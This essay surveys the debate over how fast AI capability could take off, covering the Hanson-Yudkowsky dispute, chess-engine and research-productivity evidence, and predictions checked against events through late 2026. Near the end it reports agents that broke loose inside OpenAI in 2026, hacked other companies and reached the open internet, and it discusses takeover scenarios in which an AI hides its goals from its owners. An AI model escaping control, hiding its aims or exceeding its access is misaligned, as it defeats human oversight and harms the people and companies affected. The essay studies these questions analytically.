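In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that humans had leapt ahead of chimpanzees but disputed what it implied. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science, technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unmade for a long time, until selection happened to favour them. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes as they go, and usefulness should rise more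 smoothly.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) tests this by considering why chimpanzees lack culture. One possibility is that culture is of little use until a species copies skills accurately. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected length of the chain along which it passes, so the value of culture could jump even if the underlying skills improved smoothly. Ngo gave this explanation a 40 percent probability. He gave 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills, and 15 percent to the possibility that those skills were too complex for chimpanzees to acquire. He also doubted that people would be much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version,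 and someone who had never seen culture would not have guessed how much it would help an ape.

One reader replied to Ngo that simple changes had obviously been available, since humans evolved, and that the real question was whether people would fail to find them. Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change to an ape's brain that made many fields accessible at once. He argued that designs with that property therefore exist, and that AI developers might come across one too.

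That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the leap would be as sudden. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that each animal starts from scratch, learns for a lifetime and dies before evolution takes one small step. Almost everything the animal learned is lost, so progress was bound to leap once each generation could build on what the last had learned. AI training doesn't discard everything between steps, and language models start with an enormous store of human writing. They have had much of the benefit of culture from the beginning, which makes a repeat of that particular leap less likely.

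### Chess and other software

Chess provides cleaner data than fossils do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor. Yudkowsky put that processor's speed at 2.4 billion operations a second, though elsewhere he wrote 2.8 billion.

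In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points higher should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A gap of 502 points gives 0.947, so Rybka should have scored about 95 points in 100 games against Deep Blue, using about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power.

A common rule of thumb, that each doubling of hardware adds 60 rating points, gives an estimate of software's contribution. By that rule, Deep Blue's program would have needed more than eight doublings, or about 330 times its own hardware, to match Rybka. That is about 1,600 times the hardware Rybka used. The comparison is rough, because the two machines earned their ratings against different opponents and a count of ordinary operations misses the work done by Deep Blue's hundreds of custom chess chips. Still, software accounts for much of the gain, and Yudkowsky noted that chess enthusiasts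 had put in far less effort than Intel puts into its chips.

Chess also provides the best case for a fizzle. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, and finds that performance rises linearly only if computing power grows exponentially. These are the logarithmic returns described in Yudkowsky's fizzle argument.

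But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so gaining 60 points per doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by about 1.41 each time. The odds therefore grow as the square root of computing power, which is a diminishing return but much faster than logarithmic growth. Whether chess looks like a fizzle depends on whether progress is measured in rating points or odds, and neither is obviously the right measure of what a better AI researcher would contribute.

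Accuracy scores raise the same difficulty. AI Impacts, a research group that summarized Grace's 2013 study of algorithms, reports steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy across various kinds of machine learning. A score that can't exceed 100 percent has to flatten, even though going from 90 to 99 percent removes nine in ten errors. AI Impacts also warns that progress in machine learning sped up after the study ended. Chess programs have kept improving too. According to Grace in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the Swedish association that rated Rybka gave its top program a rating of 3,558 in July 2020. She knew of no upper bound.

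Across the six fields in her earlier study, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that look fairly smooth over several years. At first glance, algorithms appear to have contributed much more to language models. One well-known estimate is that they made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is about 14 doublings, compared with seven for hardware that doubled in performance every 18 months.

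Gundlach and colleagues broke that figure down in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and added estimates from other work. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain, or fewer than seven doublings. Most of the remainder came from the transformer, which helps large training runs most. So small language models have improved at about the pace Grace found elsewhere, and the original figure applies only to large ones.

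This makes it harder to separate the contributions of software and hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offers a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments on the same problem in chess, where modern programs may be better mainly because programmers wrote them for modern machines. Growing computing power could also make progress less smooth. Ngo observed that if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea discovered late, when computing power is plentiful, causes a bigger jump. The transformer fits that description, so Grace's smooth curves are only moderate evidence that takeoff will be gradual.

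### Do more researchers help?

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that human brains combine badly, since a team with thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov had lost to him.

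Yudkowsky later added a correction noting that Kasparov had been reading the World's discussion forum during the game, so he knew his opponents' thinking without them knowing his. Yudkowsky said this weakened the evidence substantially. It was also only one game, and most of the voters were too weak to help. The team also played far better than its strongest members could have alone, which is evidence that pooling worked to some extent.

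He also claimed, more broadly, that science gains "ludicrously" little from additional scientists. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He considered several explanations. Problems may get harder as fast as fields grow. Discoveries may have to come one after another, so that extra people have nothing useful to do until the next one. Or human institutions may be to blame, because they fund the wrong work, wait for stubborn professors to retire and perhaps leave room for only a few people to feel important.

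The implications for AI depend on which explanation is true. If problems are getting harder, AI researchers will face the same problems. If each discovery depends on earlier ones, a million copies of an AI would achieve little, but a single one that thinks much faster might achieve a lot. If the trouble is bureaucracy, an AI that spreads onto more hardware could avoid it. Yudkowsky favored the last explanation, but repeated that the sociology of science is not his field. He also suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilization applies to AI, after excluding everyone who isn't a scientist and the time people spend learning what others already know.

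Economists have better evidence for the first explanation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. By the 2010s, keeping chip density doubling on its usual schedule took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster.

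Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but the two findings have very different implications for a self-improving system. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Twenty doublings of output from four of effort give an r of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. For the whole economy, productivity rose much more slowly than research effort, so r is well below 1.

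More recent work disputes even the general pattern. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain had weakened. Patents measure ideas imperfectly, but if Fort and colleagues are right, slow economic growth is poor evidence about how hard research has become.

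### Applying the records to machines

None of these records comes from a mind that improved itself. *Homo erectus* did not choose its own mutations, and chess programmers didn't get smarter as their programs improved. Yudkowsky therefore argued, as he had with Moore's law, that once a system does the work of improving itself, returns that looked steady under evolution should accelerate, provided the system is capable enough to make useful changes.

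Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find each step easier than evolution did, because they can plan. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is no use to an animal. On this argument, the evolutionary record puts an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers but doesn't show how the difficulty changes from one step to the next. Yudkowsky imagined engineers taking 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He said this would astonish him, because evolution covered the second stretch much faster than the first. If it happened, he would conclude that the engineers had matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. Language models have also acquired their abilities in a very different order from evolution's,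 so the hominid timetable is a weak guide to how long their next improvements will take.

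## The dispute with Robin Hanson and how the predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion on a shared blog in late 2008, and again on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and change almost everything. They disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. The moderator of the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* counted 45 votes for this claim and 40 against at the start, then 32 for and 33 against at the end.

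### Past trends or underlying causes

Hanson starts from the record of growth, which by his account has run at steady rates for long periods and jumped perhaps four times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded in 2008, from the timing and size of those jumps, that another was perhaps already due. The new jump would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to month instead of every 15 years.

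This is an outside view, a forecast from similar past cases that ignores the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips. Imagining the trips in more detail makes their predictions more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson therefore distrusts detailed stories about AI, and wants new concepts to prove useful on familiar problems before anyone applies them to unfamiliar ones.

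Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the Fed let inflation rise to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters should model the preferences and constraints behind such a pattern, because those stay the same when policy changes. Yudkowsky thought growth records had the same weakness, since human brains of roughly constant design had produced all recent growth, and AI would change the kind of brain producing it.

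Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never come true. Yudkowsky took this disagreement as a sign that all of them were extrapolating too far. He also thought Hanson's doubling times were too precise, and they have changed over the years. Hanson estimated a month to a year in 1998, a week to a month in 2008, and a few months or less in 2023. Olle Häggström's *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) argues, from a statistician's perspective, that Hanson has too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

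Hanson had already replied to an earlier form of this criticism in *Foom Debate, Again*, posted on 18 February 2013, ten weeks before MIRI announced the report. He denied believing in one true analogy. He took the last three jumps in growth as a weak guide, which suggested that such events are rare, that their gains have been spreading more equally each time, and that they come from better ways of sharing innovations. He added that dozens of other influences on growth had come and gone without causing a jump. He agreed that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new influence, but said economists' studies of growth would have to show why this one was special.

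That position is more careful than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but it is also closer to his own. Hanson's claim that the jumps came from better sharing is a causal claim based on three cases. The Lucas critique can explain why an old curve might break, but it does not supply a new one. Yudkowsky admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to so little data.

### More minds or better ones

Hanson envisions a future economy of ems. Because anyone with a spare computer can copy an em, investment turns into skilled labor almost immediately, which speeds up growth.

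Yudkowsky thought this missed nearly everything interesting. A fixed amount of computing power could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. He ranked better-designed minds first, faster and larger ones next, and more minds last. He favored speed over numbers because a fast processor can imitate many slow ones working in parallel, while the reverse often fails, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. He favored size over numbers because cutting one processor into ten poorly connected parts never helps and often hurts. He ranked design first because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. He admitted that the argument about size involved a lot of hand-waving, since brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence and childhood nutrition may affect both.

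Hanson read a draft and replied that leaving these effects out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible, because every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky printed this reply in a footnote and accepted the point, but said that the omissions all pushed Hanson's estimate down. He was right about the omissions he named. However, his own ranking has no numbers, so it doesn't show how far off Hanson's estimate is, or whether shortages of equipment would cancel part of the difference.

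### One project or many

If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the most advanced country might be expected to pull further and further ahead. It doesn't, Yudkowsky observed, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, since China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not cross into the other species. Whether an AI takeoff is local or global depends on which of these cases it resembles, and Yudkowsky described the extremes:

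| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too varied for AIs to trade what they learn | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code freely |
| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of projects | Few leaders | Very many |
| Source of progress | One project's unshared breakthrough | The whole economy of AIs, plus published research |
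| Growing larger | An AI spreads over more hardware and keeps one set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with their own goals |
| Gaps between projects | A late spurt turns a lead of days into a gulf | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |

Very high returns could override most of the other conditions. In Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd example, a trick gives its finder superintelligence in five seconds, and no rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds. He expected a local takeoff mainly because he expected high returns. But chess programs had improved faster once programmers began sharing their code, and Hanson had argued that designs converge as a technology matures. These two points had moved Yudkowsky "significantly", but only to thinking a global takeoff "not completely unthinkable". He added that even a global takeoff might leave people behind, because nobody can install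 a better algorithm in a human brain.

Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) reduces the dispute to how large the undiscovered insights are. He argued that for one project to win, it would have to find an insight into thinking in general, build an AI around it, and have that AI find the next one sooner than all the other teams together. The ordinary advantages of software wouldn't help, since every rival would have them. Yudkowsky had cited humans' domination of chimpanzees as evidence that such insights exist, but Hanson credited culture. He also doubted that human biases reveal much room for improvement, because a mind may have to accept some errors in order to think quickly and with few resources. He argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more intensively.

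After reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson asked again how one small project could out-innovate everyone else. He said this was like someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining that a blacksmith could create it alone. The comparison works well for a small project but less well for a large company, which doesn't have to beat the world's combined knowledge if its rivals keep much of theirs secret.

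Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky but thought one of Hanson's objections might still be unanswered. Word processors help researchers, who can then build better word processors, yet this did not set off an intelligence explosion. Häggström tentatively answered that writing might take 2 percent of a researcher's time, while an AI's thinking might be 90 percent of the work. On those figures, a perfect word processor would speed research up by about 2 percent, and infinitely fast thinking would speed it up tenfold. That is a large gain, but research could not go any faster unless the AI also shrank the remaining tenth of the work.

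Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson on a gradual takeoff and doubted that superintelligence would arrive at all. He argued that very clever people don't make themselves cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes always level off. The first point is weak evidence about software that can edit itself, and the second doesn't establish how far the process would go before levelling off.

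### The older predictions

Yudkowsky was clearly right about two things. He dismissed Cyc, a database of facts that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's team entered by hand, while Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Language models learned from ordinary text and did not need Cyc. Yudkowsky also thought hand-written AI would probably come before ems (emulations of human brains), and nobody has built an em yet.

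Hanson better predicted how AI projects would relate to one another. Yudkowsky expected their designs to differ so much that improvements to one would not carry over to others. Nearly all leading models now use the transformer, and improvements to it help with text, images and speech. Some readers who revisited the debate in 2023 objected that engineers were sharing methods, with little passing directly between the models. Developers mostly trained each new model from scratch, and averaging two models worked mainly when both had started from the same one. The objection is fair, but shared methods are enough to let a rival catch up.

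Hanson had also stressed accumulated human knowledge over clever design. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go to a superhuman level without studying human games, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that do this. Go has fixed rules and permits unlimited practice, whereas the most general systems so far began by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. On balance this evidence favors Hanson, though less decisively than the spread of the transformer does.

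Their views on hardware are easier to compare. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that the right program could run a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the famous advances depended on that growth. Someone who believed Hanson would have been less surprised by this. Yudkowsky has since said that researchers needed huge computers because they could not find better programs. He may be right, but nobody can check this until someone finds such a program.

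His defenders make a better point when they note that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. A mind might therefore take a lot of computing power to find but little to run. The emphasis on hardware was still more useful for forecasting the years after 2008.

### AlphaFold and the molecular factories

Yudkowsky's scenario begins with protein folding and ends with molecular factories. The first step came in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the structures in the field's main blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists routinely use these predictions, but no molecular factories have followed.

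Protein folding was therefore a poor milestone, because a narrow program solved a problem that Yudkowsky had treated as one for a mind already well on its way to superintelligence. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The builder of a molecular factory has to do the reverse, choosing sequences that will fold into working parts, and then has to make the parts work together. Yudkowsky can reply that he imagined a general intelligence doing all of this and offered proteins as only one possible route. AlphaFold doesn't refute that, but it removes one reason to expect the rest to follow quickly.

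It also tested one of his conditions for a global takeoff, that nobody would solve 90 percent of the folding problem before somebody else had solved 88 percent. AlphaFold suddenly took a large lead over its competitors, but the lead did not last. Within about eight months, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come close to its accuracy, and DeepMind had published its code.

### Neither stalled nor broken through

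Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to set off an intelligence explosion. Its changes to itself would be too poor to matter until it reached some level of ability, after which each improvement would speed up the next. Some systems might fall in between and make slow, steady progress, but he thought this middle range could be narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards an explosion.

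As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These problems suited automation because each had a score to improve.

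Choosing what to work on is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so 60 percent is only modest evidence of judgment. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

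So AI speeds up research a good deal but still depends on people, which is the middle range that Yudkowsky expected to be narrow. His prediction was about AI without outside help, though, and today's systems get help from thousands of engineers. He also said that people might have to do most of the improving at first, because an AI too weak at computer science would be like a mouse trying to redesign mice. And he allowed that an AI might take months or years to reach superintelligence after it began improving itself. Given these allowances, a few years of mixed human and machine research can't refute him, though they do count against a scenario in which a machine in a basement goes from obscurity to dominance over a weekend.

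### A tie at the front

No project has left the others far behind yet. Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that was a lead of about four months. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly caught up. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind.

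Conditions from both columns of Yudkowsky's table now hold. Only a few projects lead, and they keep many methods and their strongest models private, as in a local takeoff. But their designs are similar, the projects earn money by selling access, and followers catch up quickly, as in a global one.

AI projects that are level today could still end up far apart, because the faster capability grows, the larger the gap that a given head start produces. If capability doubles every four months, a project seven days ahead is about 4 percent better than its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same seven days make the project twice as good, and if it doubles every day, 128 times as good. This assumes that the rival can't copy anything. Yudkowsky's local takeoff therefore needs both very fast growth and good secrecy, and so far the leading companies have had neither for long.

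### What each side can now claim

Hanson restated his view in *AI Risk Again* (2023). He expected the next jump in growth within a few centuries, most likely because of AI, with a transition of about a decade. He argued that for one project to take over, it would have to keep its key innovation from everyone else, become better at almost everything, coordinate enormous operations and act on goals of its own. It would also have to hide those goals from its owners or move too fast for them to react. Hanson thought a decade was long enough for ordinary testing to catch such problems. He also found 2023 an odd time to worry, since chatbots were nothing like self-improving agents with hidden intentions.

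That last remark looks weaker now. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. People noticed and intervened, as Hanson would expect, but only after the agents had reached the open internet. These events don't show an AI improving itself explosively, but they make Hanson's confidence in ordinary testing harder to share.

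Opinion has also moved towards Yudkowsky on speed. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano, who had argued for a smoother rise, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, the more sceptical participant, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent.

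But the belief that has spread is only part of what Yudkowsky defended. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes that belief as three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. None of these requires a single project to leave the others behind. Hanson can fairly say that AI has so far advanced as he expected, through a whole industry with shared methods, huge computers and human knowledge. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this industry is now automating its own research, which no economy in Hanson's data ever did.

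Economists and technologists still disagree about what happens next. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement may come from the beliefs each group started with, not from what they think about AI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, offers a more concrete way to compare the two groups. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work.
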